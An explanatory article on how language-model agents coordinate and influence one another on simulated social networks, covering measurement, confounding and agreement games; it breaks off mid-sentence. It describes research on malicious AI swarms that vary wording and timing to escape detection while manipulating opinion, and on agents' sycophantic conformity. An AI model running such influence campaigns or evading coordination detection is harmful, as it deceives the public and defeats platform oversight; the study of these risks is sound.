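# Coordinated social influence among language-model agents

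## What coordinated social influence is, and how agent social networks work

Coordinated social influence happens when several accounts change what others believe or do by acting together. For most of social media's history, people or simple scripted programs ran these accounts. Since about 2023, researchers have also built and studied accounts that run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These accounts can post, reply, share and follow without a person operating them, and several of them can promote the same story.

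In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) simulated a Twitter-like platform with fifty language-model agents. Ten were instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a campaign hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other forty played ordinary users, half with politics close to the campaign's and half with opposing politics. Over fifty rounds, some of the forty began to use the hashtag, which raises the question of what would count as evidence that the ten had influenced them.

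Use of the hashtag is some evidence of influence, because none of the forty knew it at the start, and an account that used it had almost certainly picked it up from the ten, directly or through someone else. But an account already on the candidate's side may use the tag just because others do, and an opponent may quote it to attack it. A rise in posts that favour the candidate would be even weaker evidence, since half of the forty might well have written such posts anyway.

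Papers use different names for the two groups. A campaign agent, which has instructions to promote a view or behaviour, is called an "IO agent", "IO operator" or "persuader". An audience agent, which has no such instructions and whose reactions the researchers measure, is called an "organic agent", "civilian" or "persuadee". IO stands for information operation, an organised campaign to manipulate public opinion, often through accounts that hide their common control.

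### What an agent consists of

A language-model agent is a program built around a language model. On its own, the model only takes in and produces text, has no account, and keeps nothing between requests. The program supplies a persona, a memory and a list of permitted actions, and the model chooses which action to take next.

The persona is text that describes the character the model should play. One persona in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) is named ImmortalEmpyrean and has the bio "Agent economy analyst passionate about visibility strategies, platform economics, and trust dynamics". It comes from an actual account on Moltbook, a social platform whose users are AI agents, and the model also receives a sample of that account's old posts. In *Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations*, Ferraro, Galli and colleagues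 (2024) had a language model read real Twitter users' posts about the 2020 US election and extract traits ("outspoken", "critical") and political interests. The ten-and-forty experiment runs on their framework. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), an audience agent's persona is based on a number that represents its current agreement with a single policy statement, and the simulator updates the text as the number changes.

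These choices matter for any later claim about influence, because a persona is also an instruction. An agent told to be a firm supporter of a candidate will tend to talk like one, whatever it has just read.

Memory is stored text that the program feeds back to the model. The program can't feed back everything, because a model accepts a limited amount of text at once and, as Ferraro and colleagues point out, long prompts make it more prone to errors. Their program therefore keeps the agents' past actions and posts in a database and retrieves the entries relevant to the current situation. In *Multilingual Agent-Based World Modeling for Social Science* (2025), each simulated user condenses the posts it reads into a few weighted takeaways and stores them in its long-term memory.

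Simulators differ in how many actions they give agents. Ferraro and colleagues allow three: write something, re-share something, or stay inactive. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulator that can hold up to a million agents, allows 21, including searching, muting and disliking. Both lists rightly include doing nothing, because an agent that has to speak every round will produce agreement or disagreement whether or not anything it read affected it. Ferraro and colleagues record each decision as a Choice, a Reason and a Content. The same model writes the Reason, so it may not show why the agent acted.

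### The platform, and one round on it

A simulated social network is a software copy of a social platform. It consists of a database of accounts, posts, likes and follow links, plus rules that decide which posts reach whom. The follow links form the follow graph, and they have a direction. If B follows A, A's posts can reach B, but B's posts can't necessarily reach A. The feed is the list of posts the platform shows an agent on its turn, and the recommender is the rule that chooses those posts.

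In the ten-and-forty experiment the recommender supplies up to 100 posts a round, half from accounts the agent follows and half at random from the rest. OASIS imitates real platforms more closely. Its version of X ranks posts from followed accounts by likes and finds others by matching them to the user's interests. Its version of Reddit gives each post a "hot score":

h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × (t − t₀) / 45,000

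Here u and d are the upvotes and downvotes, t is the time of posting in seconds, and t₀ is a fixed starting date. Since 45,000 seconds is twelve and a half hours, a well-liked post needs ten times the net votes to rank level with one that is twelve and a half hours newer. Under a rule like this, but not under random selection, a group of accounts can change what strangers see by upvoting one another's posts, without first persuading anyone.

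Take one audience agent on Orlando and colleagues' platform, call it agent 17, and suppose that it follows one of the ten campaign agents. A round goes roughly like this:

1. The recommender fills agent 17's feed. Some of the campaign agent's posts are in it, hashtag included.
2. The program assembles a request to the model from the persona, the relevant memory, the feed and the options: write a post, reply, re-share or keep silent.
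3. The model answers, let's say, that agent 17 re-shares one of the hashtag posts.
4. The program enters the re-share in the database and adds it to agent 17's memory.
5. Once all the agents have acted, the platform updates its counts and links, and the next round begins.

Agent 17's followers may now see the hashtag in their feeds, coming from an account with no campaign instructions.

Simulators differ in how they handle time. In OASIS, a step represents three minutes, and each agent has a separate probability of being active for each hour of the day. Ferraro and colleagues query agents one after another, so later agents can react to what earlier ones have just posted. In the *Belief Cascades* testbed, the persuaders post first. The audience agents then act on a frozen copy of the platform, so they can't react to one another within a round. Each audience agent then answers a stance probe,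 a fixed question that the researchers repeat every round to estimate the agent's position on a statement.

The log matters because researchers use it to identify exposures, the recorded occasions on which a particular agent saw a particular post. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, strictly distinguish between posts that are in the database, posts that are visible to an agent, and posts that the agent encounters. Some experiments have less detailed records. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the ten-and-forty study, estimated exposure from the hashtag posts that an agent had interacted with or had received from campaign agents it followed. This estimate leaves out the random part of the feed, so the true number of exposures could be higher.

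### Six things that come apart

Agents on a social network talk, come to sound alike, work together, repeat things, change their positions and act. Observers can easily mistake any one of these behaviors for evidence of the next.

Conversation means agents reading and answering one another, and it doesn't necessarily bring their positions closer. *Simulating Influence Dynamics with LLM Agents* (Nasim, Gilani and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator in which a Red agent spreads misinformation and a Blue agent rebuts it. Each can read the other's messages, but their opposing objectives keep their positions apart however long the exchange lasts.

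Resemblance is similarity in what agents write or do. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) ran groups of twelve agents and found that agents shown a feed of one another's most-liked posts ended up with slightly more similar wording than agents shown only the topic. The groups had no campaign or shared aim. Two agents that have never interacted can also write alike if they use the same model.

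Agents coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another to pursue a shared aim. Ten campaign agents that systematically re-share each other's posts are coordinating, even if all forty audience agents ignore them.

Uptake means that others repeat or share the campaign's material, whether or not they believe it. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues caution that an agent that adopts the hashtag has joined the discussion around the campaign but has not necessarily endorsed its aims.

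Belief change is a shift in position, which for an agent means, in practice, a shift in its answers to the stance probe. Whether a language model believes anything in a fuller sense is a separate question. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, agents whose probe answers had shifted rarely mentioned the change in their posts.

Action is what an agent or person then does, such as following an account, reporting a post or, for people, voting. Someone can come to support a candidate and still not vote, and people and agents also act on things they don't believe.

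Social influence, in the strict sense, is a change in belief or behaviour that would not have happened without exposure to others. Uptake, belief change and action can all be influence, provided that exposure caused them. Even repeating a hashtag without conviction can count as a weak influence on behaviour. Coordination is a property of the senders and influence is a property of the receivers, so Orlando, Ye and colleagues measure them on different agents. They measure coordination by how densely the ten senders interact, how similar their writing is and how often they re-share the same posts. They measure impact by what the forty receivers do.

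*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) notes that investigators on real platforms detect campaigns through the joint activity of accounts rather than the content of posts. This can show that someone organised the posting, but not that it persuaded anyone. A larger number of senders isn't proof of persuasion either. When Usman and Williamson held constant the number of hostile posts each agent saw, four sources did not reliably move opinion more than one did.

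A campaign may also influence an agent indirectly, through other agents. In one run of *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026), thirty audience agents wrote 1,020 opinions while the campaign agents contributed at most 50 messages, so the audience wrote nearly everything there was to read. Katz and Lazarsfeld described a similar process among people in 1955, called "two-step flow", in which a campaign's message typically reaches a person through someone they trust.

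### From scripted bots to swarms

Information operations are much older than language models. According to Olejnik and colleagues, earlier bots were repetitive and bad at conversation, while hired operators wrote more plausibly but were slow and expensive. Neither could easily pass for many different ordinary people over a long period.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in the journal Science, argue that language-model agents remove these limits. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

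- The agents keep lasting identities and memories.
- They coordinate toward shared objectives but vary their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's responses.
- They need very little human oversight.
- They can operate across platforms.

Older botnets gain visibility through repetition, manual schedules and rigid scripts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues compared them to megaphones in a 2025 preprint. A swarm of language-model agents can instead vary both its wording and its timing, which matters for detection because existing methods generally look for accounts whose activity is suspiciously similar.

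Schroeder and colleagues' main example of an older operation is the one Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016, largely with human labour. One percent of users saw 70 percent of the agency's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this only partly to technical shortcomings, since the agency also wanted to sow distrust.

All five properties in the definition describe the senders. A swarm could have all five and persuade nobody, so the claim that swarms can manufacture a synthetic consensus, a false appearance of independent agreement, needs separate evidence. The ten campaign agents in the simulation fail to meet at least one part of the definition because they have only one platform to work on.

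The five properties don't require malice, although the name implies it. Agents that jointly spread a correction to a false rumour are also coordinating, and they influence anyone who believes the correction. Nasim and colleagues' Blue agent has this job, but each of its messages uses up part of a limited budget, while Red's resources are unlimited. Schroeder and colleagues consider clearly labelled defensive agents for real platforms and call them perhaps the most perilous countermeasure, because a government could use the same tools to suppress dissent.

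### How much people decide

At one extreme, as in older botnets, people decide what the accounts post and when, and software carries it out.

People can also set only the goal. In the simplest version of the ten-and-forty experiment, each campaign agent knew the candidate and the hashtag but not which other accounts were on its side. The ten still wrote very similar posts, though this might be because they shared a prompt and a model rather than because they adjusted to one another. In another version, the agents were given their teammates' names and told in the same prompt that "Coordination is not optional". Orlando, Ye and colleagues write that no version gave the agents explicit coordination guidelines, and the agents did choose their own tactics, but in this version people had ordered them to coordinate.

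Finally, alignment can arise when nobody has set a common goal. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied AI agents that discovered, while each was taking a timed test, that they could edit a small public wiki. The agents used it to share questions and answers. Nobody had asked them to cooperate, and each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, but they converged on the same pages, the same kinds of username and the same wording.

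Copying accounts for most of this. Agents chose an option about as often as it appeared in what they could see. For example, a page that filled a fifth of the list of recent edits drew about a fifth of the choices, and when two in ten recent usernames contained "Scout", about two in ten new ones did too. When the usual wording on a page conflicted with recent usage elsewhere on the wiki, agents followed the page 72 percent of the time. Whoever wrote first on a page set the convention for later agents. The records cover what each agent could see, not what it read, so the link to exposure is an inference, though a strong one. There was no campaign on this wiki, but De Marzo and colleagues think one would have been easy to run.

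## The logic of measurement: when resemblance is evidence of influence

Since influence is a change that would not have happened without exposure, measuring it takes a comparison:

influence = (change with exposure) − (change without exposure)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agent 17's agreement with a policy statement rises from 0.40 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 over a run with the campaign. If its agreement would have risen to 0.52 anyway, the campaign contributed only 0.03 of the 0.15 increase.

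Agents change their answers even without a campaign. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking a model "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 percent of its answers, although the question gave it no new information. An experiment that repeatedly asks agents for their position therefore needs a control group that answers the same questions but sees no campaign.

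Nobody can observe the same person both with and without exposure to a campaign. Researchers who work with agents can come much closer, because they can restart an agent with the same persona and memory and remove the campaign's posts from its feed. Models choose their words partly at random, so even runs with identical setups will differ, and researchers have to compare averages over many runs.

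### Selection, common cause and chance

On a real platform, we can observe only one history, and a resemblance between two accounts in it can have several explanations. One account may have influenced the other. They may have connected because they were already alike, which is called selection or homophily. They may have a common cause, such as the same news or the same prompt. The resemblance may also be due to chance, which is quite likely when a small group has only a few phrases to choose from.

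Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start from a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might say yes about his friend Joey for several reasons. Joey's example might inspire him. They might have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or because they both like roller coasters and are thrill-seekers in general. Or they might both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940, when jumping is safer than staying. Restraining Joey helps to keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey influences him. Likewise, deleting campaign accounts changes what an audience does only if the campaign was influencing it.

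Their formal argument is short. Each person has lasting traits that the researcher can't see, and these traits affect both whom the person befriends and how the person behaves. Joey's behaviour yesterday is then a clue to Joey's traits. Since friends tend to have similar traits, it is also a clue to Ian's traits, and so to what Ian will do today:

Joey's behaviour yesterday → Joey's traits → Ian's traits → Ian's behaviour today

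The arrows mean "is informative about", not "causes". Joey's behaviour predicts Ian's even if Joey has no effect on him. Controlling for Ian's past behaviour doesn't remove the problem, and neither does collecting more data of the same kind. This is what Shalizi and Thomas mean by "generically confounded". Without further assumptions, the same observations could occur with or without influence.

They also simulated networks without any influence. Each of 400 people had a hidden trait, tended to befriend similar people, named one friend, and changed over time according to their own trait alone. In a regression, the friend's past behaviour still helped, on average, to predict the person's present behaviour. The simulation also undermined a test by Christakis and Fowler, who had argued that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, a stronger effect from Joey to Ian than from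 Ian to Joey is evidence of real influence. In about 77 percent of 5,000 simulated networks, the estimates differed in that direction, though neither effect existed. Follow links between agents also have a direction, so researchers may be tempted to use the same test on them.

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and attribute to a shared trait what copying produced. In another of their simulations, people of two types start with choices that depend on coin flips, then copy randomly chosen neighbours. Neighbours are mostly of the same type, so eventually a person's type predicts their choice, and the association can reverse within a single run. An analyst who saw a hashtag spread mainly among agents with conservative personas could attribute this to their politics, when the first few users happened to be conservatives and their followers copied them.

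Researchers can distinguish influence from the tendency of similar agents to connect if they can observe every trait that affects behaviour, or every trait that affects friendship. For people, Shalizi and Thomas call this "Utopian". It is more feasible in a simulation, where the researchers wrote the personas, but on a public platform the agents' instructions are usually private.

### An attempt with 27 million people

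Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, tried to account for selection by observing a great deal about each person. They had data on 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger and followed the spread of a new mobile service, Yahoo! Go, for about five months after its launch in July 2007.

At first, the service seemed to spread from person to person. The percentage of contacts who had adopted it was five times as high for adopters as for non-adopters. Friends were also 100 to 500 percent more likely to adopt within two days of each other than they were in a shuffle test, in which the researchers randomly reassigned the adoption dates.

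Aral and colleagues then used 46 characteristics, including demographics, location, phone use and the kinds of pages people viewed, to estimate how likely each user was to have a friend who had adopted. They paired each user who had such a friend with a user who was about equally likely to have one but didn't. People with at least one adopter friend looked about nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users, but about three times as likely as the matched users. The researchers conclude that earlier methods overstated influence in this network by 300 to 700 percent, and that selection explained more than half of the apparent contagion.

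These figures rest on the assumption that the 46 characteristics, or things that correlate with them, capture whatever both draws people together and makes them adopt. Shalizi and Thomas discuss this very study and point out that the effect of an unmeasured trait could still be mistaken for influence. Aral and colleagues largely agree. They note, for example, that friends may have seen the same advertising, and they present their estimates of influence as upper bounds. The two papers conflict less than it might seem, because Shalizi and Thomas assume very little when they conclude that observation alone can't separate the two processes, while Aral and colleagues get an estimate by making a stronger assumption, and its reliability depends on that assumption.

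### Copies of one model write alike

The same model, with the same training and the same prompt, can write the posts of two different agents, so the agents can have much more in common than human friends, who share some tastes and some news.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar models' answers are when the models have no contact with one another. They asked each of 25 models to answer 100 open-ended requests, 50 times per request. They then converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content of a text, and computed the cosine similarity of each pair, which is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models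 from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a page about success and wealth, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

It isn't clear how far this reflects shared ideas. Jiang and colleagues compare it with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that. They found that pairs answering the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains beyond what the shared request explains.

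There is also no human baseline. Time as a river is one of the oldest human metaphors, and people might well produce it as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to test this, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

The agents score high on resemblance without having read each other's posts, whether they share ideas or only a topic and a writing style. The disagreement over which they share therefore matters little for measuring influence.

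Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten isolated copies of an agent write posts with an average similarity of 0.86, and that ten copies that can read one another's posts average 0.89. Contact accounts for at most 0.03 of that similarity, though someone who saw only the second group might take 0.89 as a sign of strong mutual influence. The effect of contact may be even smaller, because the connected copies also had more text in their context, and with only a few runs a gap of 0.03 could be due to chance.

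Real gaps can be this small. In Usman and Williamson's experiment, the feed of peer posts raised similarity by about 0.008 in one group of models and 0.011 in a group of larger ones, on a scale based on shared words rather than embeddings. They could detect this because they had 112 matched sets of runs. They counted each set as one observation, rather than each of their 35,616 posts, because posts in the same run depend on one another and treating them as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is.

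### What each control can exclude

Researchers have several ways to estimate what would have happened without exposure, and each deals with different rivals.

| Control | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of exposure | Selection and common causes, because neither decides who sees the posts | Spillover, if agents that saw the posts pass them on to agents that didn't |
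| A run without the senders | Whatever the audience would have done anyway | Whether the message mattered, or just having more to read |
| Isolated copies | Resemblance that comes from a shared model and prompt | Whether the effect comes from other agents' views or from any added text |
| Shuffled labels, such as dates or scores | Chance patterns | Selection and common causes |
| Following the same agents over time | Changes in who is present | News, model updates and anything else that reaches everyone at once |

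Comparing real adoption dates with shuffled ones does not separate influence from similarity. Among Yahoo users, the real dates clustered far more than the shuffled ones, but much of that clustering came from similar people making similar decisions at similar times.

Random assignment is the strongest control on the list, and a complete log of exposures can't replace it. The simulator in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* records which posts each agent saw and from whom. However, an agent's place in the network determines its starting opinion and affects what it sees. The paper therefore describes the link between exposure and later opinion as "controlled associations" and doesn't claim a randomized causal effect.

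Comparisons with isolated copies leave open whether any extra text would have had the same effect. Liu (2026) tested this with a placebo in *BOUNDARY_SYNC*. Five GPT-4o agents with different personas repeatedly estimated probabilities about gender stereotypes at work. At intervals, each agent received a message with the other agents' average answer, which the program blended with the agent's own to set a new starting point. The gap between an agent's next answer and its starting point was about 20 percent smaller than for isolated agents. This reduction almost disappeared when Liu turned the messages off, and it disappeared when irrelevant Wikipedia text replaced the other agents' answers.

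So added text alone doesn't explain the result. But each message also repeated the agent's own previous answer, which could have made the agent more consistent without any influence from the others. Liu didn't test messages containing only the agent's own answer, and therefore treats the estimate as an upper bound. The measure is also indirect, because it tracks how close an agent stays to its starting point rather than how close the agents are to each other.

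A comparison can also change two things at once. Usman and Williamson's feed ranked the posts by likes, so their experiment can't separate the effect of reading the posts from the effect of ranking them. They suggest adding an unranked feed to distinguish the two.

Following the same agents over time matters because a group can change when none of its members do. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, found that posts became significantly more alike over 18 weeks in 12 of the 42 Moltbook communities they studied. But agents that stayed active for at least ten of those weeks didn't significantly converge in any of the converging communities where they could test this. Newcomers' first posts were already more similar to the community they joined (0.47 on average) than to a randomly chosen one (0.34). Selection therefore seems a better explanation than influence, although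 the agents' private instructions could explain why they chose those communities.

Researchers have also used repeated observation to study people. *Latent Homophily or Social Influence?* tracked purchases of ring-back tones on an Asian mobile network over time to estimate hidden similarity, influence and outside causes together.

### Reach, uptake, stated belief and action

A study also has to choose an outcome, and outcomes differ in the baseline they need and in how hard they are to measure.

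Reach is the number of agents or people who saw the material. A campaign's own posts would have no reach if the campaign didn't exist, so measuring it doesn't require a comparison run. But reach measures only what the platform delivered, not whether the material changed anyone who saw it.

Uptake has a baseline close to zero only if the material, like the campaign's hashtag, was new to the audience. It is also hard to count. In an exploratory trial with misinformation, Usman and Williamson's keyword detector found no ordinary agent repeating the false claims, although the posts contained close paraphrases of them. Embedding similarity didn't distinguish posts that endorsed a claim from posts that rebutted it. Two language models used to label the agents' stances gave the same label in only 43.6 percent of cases, and their labels showed different directions for the treatment's effect on opinion.

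The beliefs that agents state depend on who is listening. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) put 20 agents in a discussion of a norm, such as requiring employees to return to the office. The prompts gave 16 of them a private view against the norm. Before the discussion, each agent was asked for its true opinion and told that nobody else would see the answer. During the discussion, 64 to 94 percent of the dissenters did not oppose the norm, depending on the model.

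The prompts had told dissenters that they wanted to fit in and that most others supported the norm. Without either cue, the figure was still 52 to 92 percent. This figure counts neutral statements as conformity, so it includes agents that merely avoided the issue. And because the private question came before the discussion, the experiment can't show whether the discussion changed anyone's private answer. Still, a study that relied on public posts would have found broad support in a group where four out of five agents had instructions to disagree.

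Action needs a baseline of its own, since some agents would have followed or reported the campaign's accounts whatever they had come to believe.

### Does an agent believe its answer?

YS's agents opposed the norm in private because their prompts specified that opposition. More generally, when an agent agrees with a statement in a stance probe, it might be reporting something like a belief, playing its persona, or going along with what it has just read.

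An answer looks more like a belief if the agent also defends it under challenge and draws conclusions from it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this with historical characters, such as Darwin in 1882, whose beliefs included things now known to be false. They also used a truth probe, a simple classifier that learns to separate true from false statements by a model's internal activity, unlike a stance probe, which only looks at answers. A prompt was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time, but the truth probe's readings for the character's false beliefs hardly changed.

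Further training on in-character examples also had little effect. It moved the signal by 0.05 on a scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 a typical true one, and the model defended the character's false claims only 14 percent of the time. By contrast, training that made a model broadly misaligned moved the signal for false claims about historical evils by 0.28, and that model defended false claims from a wider test set 56 percent of the time. This suggests that training can change more than what a model says, though a persona in a prompt usually doesn't.

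Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for these measurements and acknowledge that the probe may track something else, such as how plausible a sentence sounds. Their test also concerns facts, and policy opinions have no equivalent of a true answer.

Simulated audience agents generally get their personas from prompts, so the second reading is often the natural one. In *Belief Cascades*, the persona changes with the agent's measured position, so a shift in one round becomes part of the agent's instructions in the next. If the shift lasts, these persona updates may be part of the reason.

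There is also good evidence that models tend to agree with whatever they are shown. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with 93 percent of statements on certain topics when the prompt sounded like a casual chat with a friend, compared with 5 percent when the prompt was neutral and 2 percent when it asked for an expert's honest assessment. *Belief Cascades* tries to avoid this problem by probing agents on a feed of up to ten posts instead of only the latest message. This helps most when two campaigns compete, because the feed can then contain both sides. With only one campaign, an agent might just be agreeing with the feed.

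Liu found that other agents' answers stopped having an effect as soon as they were removed from the prompt. This suggests that the agents were agreeing without being persuaded, but it doesn't prove it, because nothing is left to persuade an agent once a message is gone from both its prompt and its memory. A person who had completely forgotten an argument might also return to their old view.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) questions the contrast between believing a view and merely going along with it. It records a model's own judgment on a moral dilemma, then varies how far the opposing view is from that judgment, who holds it, and how many others do. It argues that yielding and resisting come from a single process of updating beliefs. If so, an agent that yields to a large majority may be treating the majority as evidence, as people often do.

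The counterfactual definition of influence works on all three readings, because it only requires a change that exposure caused. The readings differ in how widely the change should appear and how long it should last. A changed belief should show up in other conversations and survive after the campaign stops. A change in how the agent plays its persona may end with the persona, and it is evidence about people only if the model is right about how such a person would react. Agreement with the feed should fade once the posts have left both the feed and the agent's memory. To tell these apart, researchers would have to question the agent again later, in neutral words and without the campaign's posts in view. Even short-lived agreement can matter, because the agent can re-share a false story before the agreement fades.

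## Laboratory games: how agents come to agree without a campaign

Groups of agents can reach agreement without a campaign because each agent adjusts to what it sees others do. Researchers have studied this in small games where the options have little meaning in themselves and no agent has instructions to persuade the others.

### The naming game

In the naming game, players score points by choosing the same name as their partner. Researchers had already played it with human volunteers when Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, gave it to groups of 24 language-model agents. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, which was Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One interaction goes like this:

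1. The program draws two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, a list of ten possible names (single letters, in random order) and a record of its last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points.
3. Both agents choose a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points. If they don't, each loses 50.
5. The program updates both memories and draws another pair.

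The prompt doesn't tell the agents that they belong to a group. It describes a game with a single partner, and the only goal it sets is to collect points.

With ten letters to choose from, most pairs failed to match at first. But with all four models, the whole group eventually settled on one letter, and with every model except Llama 2 this happened by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents and groups that chose from the whole alphabet also agreed on a letter.

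In a version with only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated its first choice 99.4 percent of the time when that choice matched its partner's. When the choices differed, it switched to the other letter 97.3 percent of the time. So a letter that is slightly ahead by chance produces more matches, more agents keep it, and more of the mismatched agents switch to it.

This is influence in the strict sense, because an agent's choice depends on what its partners chose. But the agents earn points for matching and have no incentive to favor a particular letter.

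### A bias that a single agent doesn't show

If the letters are interchangeable, groups should settle on each about equally often. Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory chose M in 5,079 of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with having no preference, but all 40 groups settled on M.

The preference appears by an agent's third interaction. An agent that chose M and met a partner that chose Q, then switched to Q and met a partner that chose M, next chooses M 85 percent of the time. With the letters swapped in that history, the agent next chooses Q only 45 percent of the time. The two figures would be equal if agents treated the letters alike. Across the most likely histories, agents choose M 56 percent of the time, and interactions within the group then amplify this small lead.

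Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because agents tested in isolation don't show it. The name is slightly misleading, since the percentages describe how an individual agent responds to a particular memory. The asymmetry is in the individual agent, but it doesn't appear when the agent's memory is empty, so bias tests that use single questions with no history would miss it.

The effect also varies between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups settled on M in 26 of 40 runs, and 40 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time.

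### How many committed agents overturn a name

Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already settled on a letter and introduced committed agents, which always choose the other one. A committed agent is about the simplest campaign agent possible. It never adjusts to anyone and offers no arguments. The researchers counted the convention as overturned when 95 percent of recent interactions succeeded again after the committed agents arrived. The supplement to their 2024 preprint of the same title gives the number of committed agents this took:

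| Model | Runs that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 percent. The table has no comparable figure for agents in general, because their threshold depends on both the model and the letter. The models' figures aren't fully comparable with each other either, because the Llama 3 groups had twice as many agents, and those agents remembered three interactions instead of five. A shorter memory probably makes a group easier to overturn, since a few new encounters fill it.

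The zero for Llama 3.1 shows why a baseline matters. Ashery and colleagues also ran settled groups without any committed agents, and most kept their convention. Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q, however, moved to M by themselves. Without a comparison run, someone who added one committed agent to such a group would have credited that agent with converting the other 23.

### When each agent sees the whole group

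In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025), an agent sees everyone at once, whereas players of the naming game meet one partner at a time. Half the agents start with one meaningless opinion, "k", and half with another, "z". The program repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all its "friends" with the opinion each supports, and asks which opinion it wants to support. Agents earn no points and remember nothing, not even their own last answer.

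The researchers describe the state of the group by m, the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. If everyone supports the first, m is 1, and an even split gives 0. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion approximately follows one formula:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The parameter β, called the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and at very high values it always joins the larger side. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception, as it went against small majorities to some extent.

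If 60 percent of a group supports "k", then m = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With β = 2, βm = 0.4, tanh(0.4) is about 0.38, and P = ½ × 1.38 = 0.69, so an agent that sees this level of support has a 69 percent chance of choosing "k". If all the agents keep updating by the same rule, support rises on average to 69 percent, then 82, then 93.

With β = 1, the same agent would choose "k" 60 percent of the time, which matches the existing share. This is roughly how the agents that edited the public wiki behaved. With β = 0.5, the probability is 55 percent and the majority shrinks. A small majority therefore tends to grow only when β is above 1.

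Full consensus requires more than that, because even when everyone else agrees, an agent still dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), or roughly 2 percent at β = 2. At that rate, a group of 50 averages about one dissenter at any time and will soon reach full agreement, while a group of 1,000 averages about 18 and almost never will. To keep the expected number of dissenters below one, β has to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group size, the threshold De Marzo and colleagues derive, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

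Larger groups face a second difficulty, because in most models β falls as the list of friends gets longer. The two trends together set a critical group size, beyond which the time needed for consensus grows exponentially. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hadn't reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group tested.

The "human scale" in the title is Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain around 200 personal relationships. But no people played this game, and reading a list of 1,000 opinions isn't much like maintaining 1,000 relationships. The paper has better evidence that more capable models followed the majority more consistently.

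### Hashtags and human groups

*Simulating hashtag dynamics with networked groups of generative agents* (Jha, Priniski and colleagues, 2025) used a game closer to social media. Agents read a short account of an event. In each of several rounds, they wrote any hashtag of up to five words for it and scored a point if it matched that of a randomly assigned neighbour. The agents were linked in a "small world" network, where most links stay within clusters but a few shortcuts keep any two agents only a few steps apart.

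The network's shape can affect whether a group reaches agreement. In an earlier naming game with people, groups in which any two members could meet agreed on a name, while groups arranged in a ring did not.

To measure coherence, Jha and colleagues calculated the entropy of each group's hashtags. The standard formula is

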